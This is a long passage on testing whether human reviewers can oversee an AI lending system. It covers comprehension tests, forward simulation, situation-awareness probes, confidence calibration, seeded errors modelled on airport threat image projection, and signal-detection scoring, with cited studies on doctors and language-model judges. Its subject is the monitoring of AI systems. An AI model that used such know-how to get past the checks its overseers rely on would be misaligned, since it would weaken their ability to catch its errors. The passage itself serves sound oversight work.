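A reviewer with little time needs to know where to look. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were more positive about using the AI's strengths and weaknesses to find points it had awarded unjustly. The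 workshops were about the experts' experiences and needs, so they can't establish that this approach catches more errors, but it is at least feasible in the time.

The lender can write test questions from the system's documentation. For example, it could describe an applicant whose payslip shows £600 but no pay period, and ask what the reviewer would check and why. This is a better question than "Can the system make mistakes?", which is too easy. If the documentation shows that the system's data included few self-employed applicants, the lender could also give the reviewer five files and ask which recommendation they would trust least.

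Some of the limitations in the test should be invented, because otherwise a reviewer who distrusts everything will get full marks. Suppose the test lists ten real limitations and ten invented ones, and a reviewer marks nine of the real ones and six of the invented ones as real. A simple score is the share of real limitations she marked minus the share of invented ones, 90% − 60% = 30 percentage points. Someone who marks all twenty scores zero. In practice, false beliefs about the system's limits lead reviewers to override correct recommendations.

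The answer key can also be wrong. Developers may have fixed a fault that the documentation still lists, or introduced one that it omits. If a reviewer gives an "incorrect" answer that matches the system's recent errors, the lender should correct the documentation and mark her answer correct. It should also repeat the test after each major update.

### Understanding a particular recommendation

For an individual file, the lender can ask the reviewer which facts the recommendation rests on and what would reverse it. For example, the system advised refusing the applicant with the £600 payslip. A reviewer who answers "Her income is too low" is only repeating the system's conclusion. A better answer is that the system treated £600 as a month's pay and would probably recommend approval if it used the true monthly figure of about £2,600. The lender can check this by correcting the figure and rerunning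 the application.

A test of whether a reviewer understands an AI system's recommendation should ask her how the system would behave if the facts were different. Testers should not mark her answer against the system's own written explanation. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* that a large language model produces its recommendation and its rationale by the same process of text generation, so the rationale is a plausible story rather than a view of the model's inner workings. A reviewer who can repeat the rationale has shown only that she understands that story.

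### Forward simulation

Forward simulation tests that ability directly. The reviewer predicts what the system will recommend for altered files, in the following steps:

1. The lender picks files like those the reviewer normally sees and records the system's recommendation for each.
2. It changes one fact in each file, for example the pay period, the size of an existing debt or the applicant's first name.
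3. It runs the altered files through a copy of the system and keeps the results hidden.
4. The reviewer sees the original file, the original recommendation and the change, and predicts the new recommendation.
5. The lender counts the correct predictions and corrects the count for guessing.

The instructions for the fourth step must tell the reviewer to predict the system's recommendation, even if she thinks it will be wrong. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave people the same instruction about a "robot", which was really a language model. Participants saw its answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to an altered version. In one pair, the first question was whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second was whether it could outrun a sports car.

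Participants in Hong and Roth's study made their predictions first without the model's explanation and then with it. The difference in accuracy between the two rounds measures how much the explanation adds to people's understanding. Explanations improved predictions, although the size of the gain depended heavily on how Hong and Roth altered the questions. If a lender has the same reviewers do both rounds, some of the improvement may come from a second look, so it would do better to give the explanations to a random half of its reviewers.

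Suppose a reviewer predicts 32 of 40 outputs correctly. That sounds good until one learns that the system recommended approval for 28 of the altered files, so that always answering "approve" would have scored 28. The skill score is the share of the remaining distance that she covered:

skill = (correct predictions − baseline) / (number of files − baseline) = (32 − 28) / (40 − 28) = 0.33.

A score of 1 means every prediction was correct, 0 means she did no better than the baseline, and a negative score means she did worse.

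The baseline should be the best score a simple rule could get, and predicting that the recommendation never changes may score higher than "always approve". Hong and Roth measured how often language models acting as judges repeated the original answer, and a hurried reviewer could do the same. If only 8 of the 40 changes reversed the recommendation, this rule would score 32, and a reviewer who also scored 32 would have a skill of (32 − 32) / (40 − 32) = 0. The lender can avoid this by choosing files so that about half of the changes reverse the recommendation and about half of the new recommendations are approvals. Then neither rule would score much more than 20.

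On a test of only forty files, a reviewer who gets 80% right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 65% to 90%, which includes the 70% she would get by always answering "approve". The test is therefore better for comparing the whole team before and after training than for ranking individuals.

### Pause-and-ask probes

Only a test during the job can show what a reviewer has noticed halfway through a real file. Research on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is going on around her, offers a method. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, which Mica Endsley developed for aviation, the experimenter freezes a flight simulation at an unpredictable moment, blanks the displays and asks the pilot what is there, what it means and what will happen next. The score is the share of answers that match the state of the simulation.

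At the lender, the software would blank the screen while a reviewer was working on an application and ask her what income the payslip shows, whether it matches the figure the system used, and when the letter will go out if she confirms the recommendation. A reviewer who can't answer the second question probably hasn't compared the two figures. The third question matters because she may have less time to change the outcome than she thinks. Gaube and colleagues also consider situation awareness necessary when a person has to take over from a failing system.

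But asking the questions changes how people review. A reviewer who has had to recall one applicant's income will look at incomes more carefully in later files, perhaps at the expense of everything else. If the log shows that reviewers opened the payslips for 60% of files before the questions started and 85% afterwards, the questions have improved the review, but good answers are no longer evidence of how people reviewed without them.

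The lender can reduce the effect by keeping probes rare, varying the questions and choosing the days at random. It can then compare the logs for days with and without probes, although a reviewer who has learned to expect questions may behave differently on both. If the lender asks only after she has submitted her decision, the probe can't influence that file. But it then also tests her memory, and a careful reviewer may have checked a figure and forgotten it a minute later. In a related method, the screen stays visible and the lender measures how quickly the reviewer finds the answer. This is fairer to people who know where to look but don't memorise what they read.

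### Knowing one's own limits

A reviewer who recognizes when a case is too hard for her can ask a colleague. To test whether she recognizes this, the lender asks her after each test decision how likely it is to be right, then compares her estimates with how often her decisions match the reference standard.

Suppose the reviewer decides 100 files. She is 90% confident about 60 of them and gets 45 right, and 60% confident about the other 40 and gets 26 right. Her average confidence is 78% and her accuracy is 71%, so she is overconfident by seven percentage points. Her confidence is also a weak guide to which decisions are right, since she is right 75% of the time when she is 90% confident and 65% of the time when she is 60% confident. The lender needs to check both measures, because a reviewer with the same accuracy who answered "71%" every time would show no overconfidence, but her ratings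 would be useless for deciding which files need a second opinion.

A single score can hide this. The Brier score, for example, is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where a right decision counts as 1, a wrong one counts as 0, and a lower score is better. The reviewer in the example scores 0.218, while her colleague with the constant answer scores 0.206.

Misleading advice can make confidence even less useful. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, ran a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, and their confidence was not a reliable guide to which answers were correct. Reviewers should therefore rate their confidence on some files with wrong recommendations as well as on files they decide alone.

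He and colleagues studied how people who overrate themselves use advice. Their 249 participants answered two batches of six logic questions with help from an AI that was right on four questions in each batch. After each batch, participants estimated how many they had got right. In the first batch, those who overestimated their score averaged 45% accuracy, compared with 61% for those who judged it correctly and 72% for those who underestimated it. The overestimators also switched to the AI's answer in only 32% of disagreements, compared with 53% for those with accurate estimates. They relied on the AI too little, which is the opposite of automation bias. Reviewers like them at the lender would probably override correct recommendations.

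Part of the gap in accuracy is an artefact of how participants were grouped. If all participants guess that they got four questions right, those who got three count as overestimators and those who got five as underestimators. The overestimators will then have lower scores even if self-assessment has no effect. To avoid this, the lender should measure self-assessment on one set of files and performance on another.

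He and colleagues also tested a tutorial as a remedy. Between the batches, some participants answered four practice questions and saw where they had gone wrong and why. Among those who had misjudged their score, the average misjudgement fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among the overestimators, which was not statistically significant, but fell from 73% to 55% among the underestimators. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made underestimators feel superior to the AI. A simpler explanation is that many of them had been lucky in the first batch and were not lucky again. Across all participants, the tutorial had no significant effect on performance in the second batch. Such feedback can make reviewers' self-assessments more accurate, but the lender shouldn't assume it will improve their decisions.

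### When explanations produce agreement without understanding

The lender could have the system explain each recommendation, but reviewers may choose not to look at the explanations. Alex Chan of Harvard Business School asked people to act as loan officers and review real applications for $10,000 loans with an AI system's help. According to Infobae's *Los empleados no están cuestionando lo suficiente los consejos de la IA* (2026), they often chose not to see why the system considered one applicant riskier than another, even though the explanation might have revealed whether race or gender played a part. They skipped explanations more often when their bonuses depended on repayment. Providing an explanation with every file is therefore weak evidence that reviewers understand the recommendations.

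People who do read explanations may simply agree with the AI more. MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social ventures, had 72 experts and 156 volunteers from its community screen 48 entries to a health challenge. They made some decisions alone, some with a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some with a recommendation and a written rationale. The main report of the experiment, the conference paper *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 decisions. People screened better with either kind of AI help than alone. But the rationales made them follow the recommendations more often without improving their decisions beyond what the bare recommendations achieved.

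In the earlier working paper, the rationales made no significant difference on objective criteria. On subjective criteria, where there was little to check, people followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. The pattern was the same for experts and non-experts, so the lender can't count on its reviewers' experience to protect them from this effect. "Quality" is also harder to establish here than in lending, because nobody can observe whether a rejected venture would have succeeded. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the benchmark was the judgement of four human experts.

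Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that explanations made 27 people solving visual puzzles more confident but not more accurate. Participants were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.66 alone, 3.61 after the answer, and 3.81 after the explanation.

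The result was quite different with questions from the American law school admission test. Eighty people worked with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answer corrected 27.5% of its mistakes, while those who also saw a language model's explanation corrected 47.5%. The explanations also raised agreement with the AI's correct answers from 62.5% to 89.2%.

SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) offers a plausible reason for the contrast. A reader can check a claim about an argument against the passage, but checking a verbal description of a visual pattern takes much more work. The article connects this with five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Over-reliance on the AI varied with the difficulty of the task, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake, as one would expect if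 people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit.

Fact-checking is another task in which people can check the AI's answer. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants decided whether to accept a language model's verdict on a claim and could open two passages of evidence. Explanations did not increase over-reliance, and participants often used the evidence to identify persuasive but misleading explanations.

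A reviewer at the lender can check an explanation such as "monthly income of £600 is too low for this loan" in seconds if the payslip is displayed beside it, but "the applicant's overall profile suggests elevated risk" gives the reviewer nothing to check. To measure the effect of its explanations, the lender can show them on a random half of test files and compare the hit rate and false-override rate with and without them. If both rates fall when explanations are shown, reviewers may only be agreeing with the AI more often.

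### From "understood" to "would catch an error"

Reviewers' claims to understand an AI system are weak evidence that they will catch its errors, though organisations often infer that reviewers who understand a system will do so. In the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people who saw written explanations rated their understanding at 4.10 out of 5 and corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes. Those who saw the AI's probabilities for each answer gave a similar rating, 4.21, but corrected 37.5%. With only 20 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance (p = .055 across all the AI-assisted groups). In the law-school experiment, the people who rated their understanding highest also corrected the most mistakes, so such ratings aren't always misleading, but they can't replace a count of errors caught.

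Tested understanding ought to be a better guide to whether a reviewer will catch errors. To find out, researchers would have to correlate each reviewer's comprehension score with the share of errors she catches in other files. None of the experiments described here does this. Hong and Roth test understanding without asking anyone to catch errors, while Cohen's and Lane's teams measure decisions without testing understanding. The lender therefore has to check for itself whether reviewers who understand the recommendation are better at catching errors.

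There are good reasons to doubt that reviewers who understand a system are better at catching its errors. A reviewer might predict perfectly that the system will refuse anyone who has changed jobs in the past year, and approve of the rule even where it is mistaken. Another might know nothing about the system but catch every misread wage by comparing each payslip with the application form. Attitudes to AI matter as well. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites research by Beck and others in which these attitudes predicted error detection better than demographic characteristics did, and people who viewed AI favourably relied on it too much.

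The lender's ten reviewers are too few to show whether comprehension scores are related to hit rates. A correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 0.9, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. The lender could pool results over several quarters or with other lenders, but it would be simpler to seed errors among ordinary files and count how many each reviewer catches. Tests of understanding would then help explain why reviewers missed the others.

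The lender also should not rely on a supplier's assurance that its explanations are easy to understand. Bug.hr's *Samo 0,7 % objašnjive AI testirano na ljudima* reports on an MIT Lincoln Laboratory review of 18,254 papers about explainable AI. Only 126, or 0.7%, supported their claims with tests on people.

### Reviewers who are less able than the system

The reviewer from the unaided test was right in about 91% of ordinary cases and the system in 96%. People often worsen the results of a system that is more accurate than they are. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* lists studies of radiology, baggage screening and face matching in which people with AI help did worse than the AI would have alone. If this reviewer handled all 10,000 files and overrode the system whenever she disagreed, she would correct 240 of its 400 errors (60%) but introduce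 768 new ones (8% of the 9,600 decisions it got right). The lender would then have 928 wrong decisions.

Yet she may know things that the system doesn't. An applicant may have told her on the phone that a gap in his income was due to surgery, or sent a letter confirming a new job. Suppose she overrides the system only when she has such information, and so corrects 120 errors and introduces 30. The lender then makes 400 − 120 + 30 = 310 wrong decisions, fewer than the system's 400, even though her general judgement hasn't improved.

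If wrongly overriding a recommendation is as bad as wrongly accepting one, the reviewer should override only when the recommendation is more likely to be wrong than right. Before she looks at a file, the odds that the recommendation is wrong are 400 to 9,600, or 1 to 24. To justify an override, her evidence must therefore be more than 24 times as likely to turn up when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. Her general opinion is too weak, since she disagrees with 60% of wrong recommendations and 8% of correct ones, a ratio of 7.5. A payslip proving that the system confused a weekly wage with a monthly one could easily be strong enough.

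A reviewer also has to recognise when the AI system already has the same information as her. Sky News Arabia's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يوافقك.. وقد يزيد ثقتك بقرار خاطئ* describes MIT research on people who ignore the overlap between their information and an AI system's. They may count the same fact twice, and in some circumstances the person and the system together do worse than either alone. For example, a reviewer who notices a missed credit-card payment may treat the system's recommendation to refuse as independent support for her view, even though both are based on that payment.

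The lender can test for this by giving reviewers files with and without a document that the system has never seen, such as the employer's letter. A reviewer who uses the letter well should override more of the wrong recommendations when she has it, without overriding more of the correct ones. If her decisions are the same either way, she isn't using the letter. For every test file, the lender should also ask her which facts she relied on and whether the system already had them.

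## Planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them

A *seeded error* is a recommendation that the lender knows to be wrong and places among the ordinary ones. It is harder for reviewers to prepare for than a competence test, in which they know that every file is a test. The lender can use the share of seeded errors that reviewers override to estimate their hit rate in daily work, without having to establish the right decision in thousands of files.

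Suppose each of the lender's ten reviewers receives 20 files with planted errors a quarter, on top of the usual 1,000 files. If a reviewer overrides the AI's decision on ten of the 20, her catch rate is 50%. The usefulness of that figure depends first on how the lender makes and disguises the planted files.

### The procedure

1. **List the failures that matter.** The lender can draw on the system's documentation, complaints and past overrides. Its list might include misread wages, debts counted twice and credit records that belong to someone else. The failures that would hurt applicants most should get the most seeds.
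2. **Build realistic wrong recommendations.** The lender takes a closed application whose right decision it is sure of, changes the name and contact details, and writes the recommendation that the fault would have produced. A misread wage has to carry through to the risk score and the explanation, or the reviewer may notice the mismatch instead of the wage. The payslip that exposes the fault must be in the file, so that nobody can blame a miss on missing evidence.
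3. **Mix them with correct recommendations.** Besides the ordinary files, the lender adds 20 disguised files per reviewer whose recommendations are right. Without these controls, a reviewer who objects to anything that looks planted would get full marks.
4. **Hide them.** Seeds and controls arrive at random times with ordinary dates and reference numbers, and only the few people who run the test know which files they are.
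5. **Record the response.** The log should show the decision, the reviewer's reason, the documents she opened and the time she took. The lender should settle beforehand whether referring a file to a colleague counts as a catch.
6. **Stop the decision from taking effect.** Whatever the reviewer decides, the software must hold back the letter, the payment and any entry in a credit register. The lender should test this block before the first seed goes out. It should also keep seeds out of its business statistics and out of the data that developers use to retrain the system.

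The requirement in the second step comes from *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which planted errors to test language models that check other models' work. Each of the 19 tasks had a correct and a wrong version of the same recommendation, and the evidence against the wrong one was always visible. The paper also counted "right-reason" hits, meaning rejections that named the actual fault. The lender should do the same. If a reviewer overrides ten seeds but gives an irrelevant reason for four of them, she has found the planted fault in only six.

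It also matters why a reviewer missed an error. Gaube and colleagues note that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how able the overseer is to identify them, and how well the available interventions work. A reviewer who confirmed a seeded refusal may never have opened the payslip, and the log will show whether she did. If she opened it, only a conversation with her can establish whether she overlooked the pay period or noticed it and decided that an override wasn't worth the paperwork. She needs training if she overlooked it, but if the paperwork put her off, the override form needs to be shorter.

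### What to tell reviewers, and what applicants risk

The lender could seed errors into live applications instead of closed ones. The files would be perfectly realistic, but if the block failed, a real person would be wrongly refused. Even if it worked, her application would be delayed by having to go back for a proper review. Closed files avoid both problems, but they still take up reviewers' time. At sixteen files a day, twenty seeds and twenty controls take each reviewer two and a half days, so the whole team would spend 25 working days a quarter on closed files while real applicants wait. The disguised files also contain real people's financial details, so the lender should remove whatever the test doesn't need. And since a conscientious reviewer may ring the applicant to ask about a payslip, someone on the test team has to answer the phone number in the file.

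Reviewers can't easily refuse a test that their employer runs, so a signed consent form means little. It seems fairer to tell them in advance that seeds exist, roughly how many there are and what the lender will do with the results, and to consult them about all three, without revealing which files are seeds. An unannounced programme may come closer to measuring ordinary behaviour, since people who know of a test may work more carefully. But once someone recognises a seed, reviewers may suspect that every odd recommendation is a trick. Being observed changes reviewers' behaviour less in a permanent, announced programme than in a single announced week, because they work under the same conditions all year.

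Airports use both approaches. They tell baggage screeners that the X-ray machines sometimes display fictional threats, and they also send people through the checkpoint with real prohibited items in their bags. The lender could similarly submit an invented person's application through its ordinary website, which would test the system and the reviewer together.

### Threat image projection

Airports have run seeded-error programmes for decades. In threat image projection (TIP), an X-ray machine projects a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife onto the image of a passenger's bag, and the software records whether the screener presses the button for a suspected threat. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* describes a regulated British programme that the company has supported for over 20 years. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace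 the principle behind TIP to a 1964 remark by Broadbent about radar monitors and industrial inspectors.

The largest evaluation, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The machines projected a fictional threat onto 2.9% of bags. Screeners knew they were being monitored, and when they reported a threat they learned at once whether it was fictional. If it was, they had to examine the bag again without the projection, because it could also contain a real threat. A lender that plants errors in live applications likewise needs reviewers who catch one to check the application again without it.

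Buser and colleagues also checked TIP scores against nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past 474 of the screeners. Screeners with better TIP scores were more likely to find the real items. This is much better evidence than most oversight measures have, because the covert tests used real items instead of TIP's artificial images. Earlier results were mixed. Buser and colleagues report that Mitroff and others found a correlation of 0.31 between TIP and covert test results in one data set and no correlation in another.

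A known weakness of planted errors is that they can look unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible artefact, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. They reported these problems in 65% of the images that showed the threat among loose items in a tray, but in only 8% of those that showed it in a bag. An hour's introduction to the artefacts may have made the screeners unusually alert to them, and when asked for a general impression they called only 14% of the images artificial. But if screeners learn to spot artefacts, they may score well on planted images while missing real weapons. A reviewer at the lender might similarly learn that seeded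 payslips always come from the same employer.

Screeners can also become familiar with the planted objects. QinetiQ counts this among TIP's benefits, and it is one for training, but a high score on familiar objects may overstate how well a screener would find unfamiliar ones. The airport had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, showing each object from four angles, so each library contained only about 250 objects. The average screener saw about 1,650 projections during the study. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images every year, and the lender should retire its seeds too.

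The usual TIP score also measures only the hit rate, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would score 100%, regardless of how many false alarms that caused. Buser and colleagues point out that a different version, which shows stored images of whole bags, can include harmless bags and so measure false alarms as well.

### Separating skill from readiness to object

Signal detection theory combines the hit rate and the false-override rate into two other numbers. *Sensitivity* (d′, pronounced "d prime") measures how well a reviewer tells wrong recommendations from right ones. The *criterion* (c) measures how much evidence of a fault she requires before she overrides. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false-override rate,

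d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)].

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a normal curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, that has that percentage of the area under the curve to its left. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(2.08%) is about −2.04.

In the model behind the formulas, every file gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious the recommendation is. Wrong recommendations look more suspicious on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, and she overrides any recommendation whose suspiciousness exceeds her threshold. The measure d′ is the distance between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations, and c is the distance from the midpoint between those averages to her threshold. A positive c means she leans towards confirming.

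Team C overrode half of the wrong recommendations and 2.08% of the correct ones, so its d′ is 0 − (−2.04) = 2.04 and its c is −½ (0 − 2.04) = 1.02. The d′ means its reviewers can tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, unlike Team B's, whose random overrides give a d′ of 0. The positive c means Team C's reviewers need fairly strong evidence before they object.

If d′ is low, reviewers need better training or evidence that is easier to see, such as a payslip beside the income the system used. If c is badly placed, the instructions and incentives need to change, for example by shortening the form for overrides. The table shows what would happen to Team C's 10,000 files if only one of the two numbers changed.

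| Change | d′ | c | Hit rate | False-override rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.04 | 1.02 | 50% | 2.1% | 400 |
| Readier to object | 2.04 | 0.50 | 70% | 6.4% | about 740 |
| Slower to object | 2.04 | 1.56 | 29% | 0.5% | about 330 |
| Better at telling right from wrong | 3.00 | 1.02 | 68% | 0.6% | about 180 |

A manager who saw only the 50% hit rate would probably urge the team to object more often. Doing so would catch 80 more errors but introduce about 420 new ones. If missing a wrong recommendation is as bad as overriding a correct one, the best criterion for this team is ln(24)/d′, or 1.56, because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1. If missing a wrong recommendation is five times as bad, the 24 becomes 24/5 and the best criterion falls to about 0.77. So the lender can't tell whether its reviewers object too rarely until it decides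 how much worse one mistake is than the other.

The lender can calculate *F* better by having senior underwriters re-decide the ordinary files that reviewers overrode than by relying on the controls alone. With 20 controls and a true false-override rate of 2%, most reviewers would override none of the controls. For Team C, the underwriters would examine 400 files and find that 200 of the recommendations had been correct. Dividing 200 by the 9,600 correct recommendations gives an *F* of 2.08%, and a small error in the 9,600 would hardly change the result.

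The formulas fail for perfect scores, since z(100%) is infinite. A standard correction, which Chen and colleagues also use, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. A reviewer who overrides all 20 seeds and none of the 20 controls then has adjusted rates of 97.6% and 2.4%, and a d′ of 3.96. If she were also perfect on 100 of each, her d′ would be 5.16, so the lender shouldn't compare such scores between tests of different lengths.

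A high catch rate can conceal a tendency to reject correct recommendations too. In Chen and colleagues' study, five language models rejected, on average, at least 99% of the planted errors, however long the accompanying account of the work was. But as the account grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model wrongly rejected rose from 58% to 96%. These results don't show how often people would do this, but a reviewer with the same pattern would look nearly perfect in any test that contained only errors.

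Accuracy can hide a change in the criterion too. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone and some with an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But in the three groups that saw a recommendation, the criterion c was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than among people working alone, so they needed less evidence to say the theme was present. Another group explored the evidence with the AI's help but saw no recommendation, and its criterion did not differ significantly from that of people working alone.

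In that experiment, a "hit" meant spotting a theme, so a lower criterion meant participants were readier to report a theme, not readier to override the AI. The closest parallel at the lender would be reviewers who need less evidence of risk to refuse an applicant after seeing the system's recommendations. An overall hit rate might not reveal this shift, so the lender should report wrong approvals and wrong refusals separately. Benk and Miller add that people who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present but shifted their criterion just as much. Their participants were lay people who made 20 judgements each, so the result may not hold for professional underwriters.

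### How many seeds are enough

A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 70%. If she catches 50 of 100, the interval runs from about 40% to 60%. Halving the width of the interval takes roughly four times as many planted errors.

The lender can pool the results to estimate the whole team's catch rate. If the reviewers catch 100 of 200 seeds, the interval is about 43% to 57%, provided the seeds are all different. If all ten reviewers receive the same 20 files, one unusually hard file can produce ten misses, and the true uncertainty is greater. Pooling also works with very few seeds per person. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands gave a fairly precise refusal rate for its testers as a group but almost no information about any one of them.

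Comparing individuals requires *reliability*, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, recommended pooling TIP data and using a large, representative library of threats before judging individual screeners. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough to keep the average hit rate below 90%. With easier images, nearly everyone catches nearly everything, and the remaining differences in scores are mostly due to chance.

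They found that reliability grew as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. If a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Given a reliability of 0.7 with 100 seeds, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 seeds and reaching 0.9 about 390. With only 20 seeds, reliability would be about 0.32, so two-thirds of the variation between the reviewers' scores would be noise. These estimates assume that the lender's reviewers differ from one another about as much as the airport's screeners do. Buser and colleagues cite 0.7 as sufficient for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, where a score has consequences for the person. At 20 seeds a quarter, the lender would take almost five years to reach 390.

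Riz à Porta and colleagues explain that, under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, according to Buser and colleagues. The lender should not do either on the basis of one quarter's seeds, but it could reasonably use the results to decide what the whole team should practise.

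### Why rare errors are easier to miss

People are less likely to find a target when targets are rare. Buser and colleagues call this the target prevalence effect and cite several experiments that demonstrate it. Riz à Porta and colleagues attribute the lower detection of rare threats to a shift in how people tend to respond. In the terms used here, c rises, meaning that searchers who almost never find a target come to require more evidence before reporting one.

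A test with many planted errors can therefore overstate how well reviewers catch errors in ordinary work. For example, a reviewer might have Team C's sensitivity and always choose the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes. In a test where half of the recommendations are wrong, her best criterion is 0 and she catches 85% of the errors. In ordinary work, where 4% are wrong, her best criterion is 1.56 and she catches 29%, although she is equally skilled in both. Real reviewers won't adjust so exactly, but the example shows how far a test score can be from performance on the job.

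At the lender, 20 seeds and 20 controls would raise the share of wrong recommendations in a reviewer's files from 4% to 5.8%, which probably won't change her behaviour much. With 100 of each, the share would be 11.7%. The lender can get a more precise estimate by running the programme for longer instead of seeding more heavily, but then it has to assume that her performance stays about the same.

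In airports, by contrast, real bombs are so rare that a screener may never see one. TIP deliberately makes threats more common, both to keep screeners looking and to measure how well they do. The resulting hit rate describes screeners who regularly see fictional threats, and it might no longer apply if the airport switched the projections off. A lender whose system was wrong once in 10,000 cases would face much the same problem.

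### Experiments with doctors

Medical researchers have tested doctors with wrong computer advice for more than twenty years. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study by Alberdi and others in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule incorrect advice in 33% to 48% of cases, a hit rate of 52% to 67%. It also cites a 2003 study by Tsai and others in which physicians reading electrocardiograms did better with correct advice than alone, but far worse than alone when the advice was wrong. The 2023 mammography experiment with deliberately wrong AI ratings is a more recent example.

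Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent experiment, reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, in which the AI system deteriorated while people were using it. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They describe the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Everyone read that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but the experimenters had edited its recommendations so that they were right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten cases, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

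Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so 58% is also their hit rate there, only 8 points above what they would have scored by ignoring the AI and guessing. Without correct recommendations in that block, we can't calculate a false-override rate or tell whether participants were recognizing errors or were just inclined to object.

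After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes. Many must have overridden individual recommendations without concluding that the system was failing. The lender can test for this separately by planting the same fault in several files in one week and seeing whether anyone reports a pattern. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once, may be better able than a busy physician to notice such a decline.

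The first block resembles review of a highly reliable system, because the AI was wrong in only one of ten cases. Participants made an average of about 1.9 mistakes. At most one of those could come from following the AI, so on average at least 0.9 came from rejecting correct recommendations, a false-override rate of at least 9%. The AI alone would have scored 90%. Gaube and colleagues cite research by Rieger and others (2025) for the risks that overseers miss wrong outputs and introduce errors of their own.

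The experiment has clear limits. The participants heard isolated recordings without a patient to examine, and the collapse from 90% to 0% within 40 cases was much more abrupt than most real failures. The blocks also came in the same order for everyone, so tiredness might explain part of the decline. Tiredness seems unlikely to be the main reason, because the participants who first judged each sound without the AI did not get significantly worse at those unaided judgments.

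In *A human in the loop is not a control*, the commentator Neely (2026) concludes that organisations should seed known errors, measure how often reviewers catch them and set thresholds at which the machine must defer. He doubts that a credit officer would do better than these physicians, but that depends on the error. A misread wage is visible on the payslip, whereas a faint heart murmur takes a trained ear to detect, so a reviewer who struggles with tasks like detecting murmurs might be perfectly good at checking wages. This is another reason to report catch rates by type of fault.

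### Judging before seeing the recommendation

Half of the participants in the heart-sound experiment classified each recording before they saw the AI's answer and could then revise their judgement. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about the case first. Given the earlier result by Buçinca and others, Schlicker and colleagues expected it to reduce over-reliance.

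They found no overall benefit from judging first. In the last block, participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation at the start. With 24 people in each group, the reported spread of scores implies a 95% confidence interval for that difference of roughly −2 to 27 percentage points, so the result doesn't establish that judging first does harm. But it gives a lender no reason to expect large gains from adding the step.

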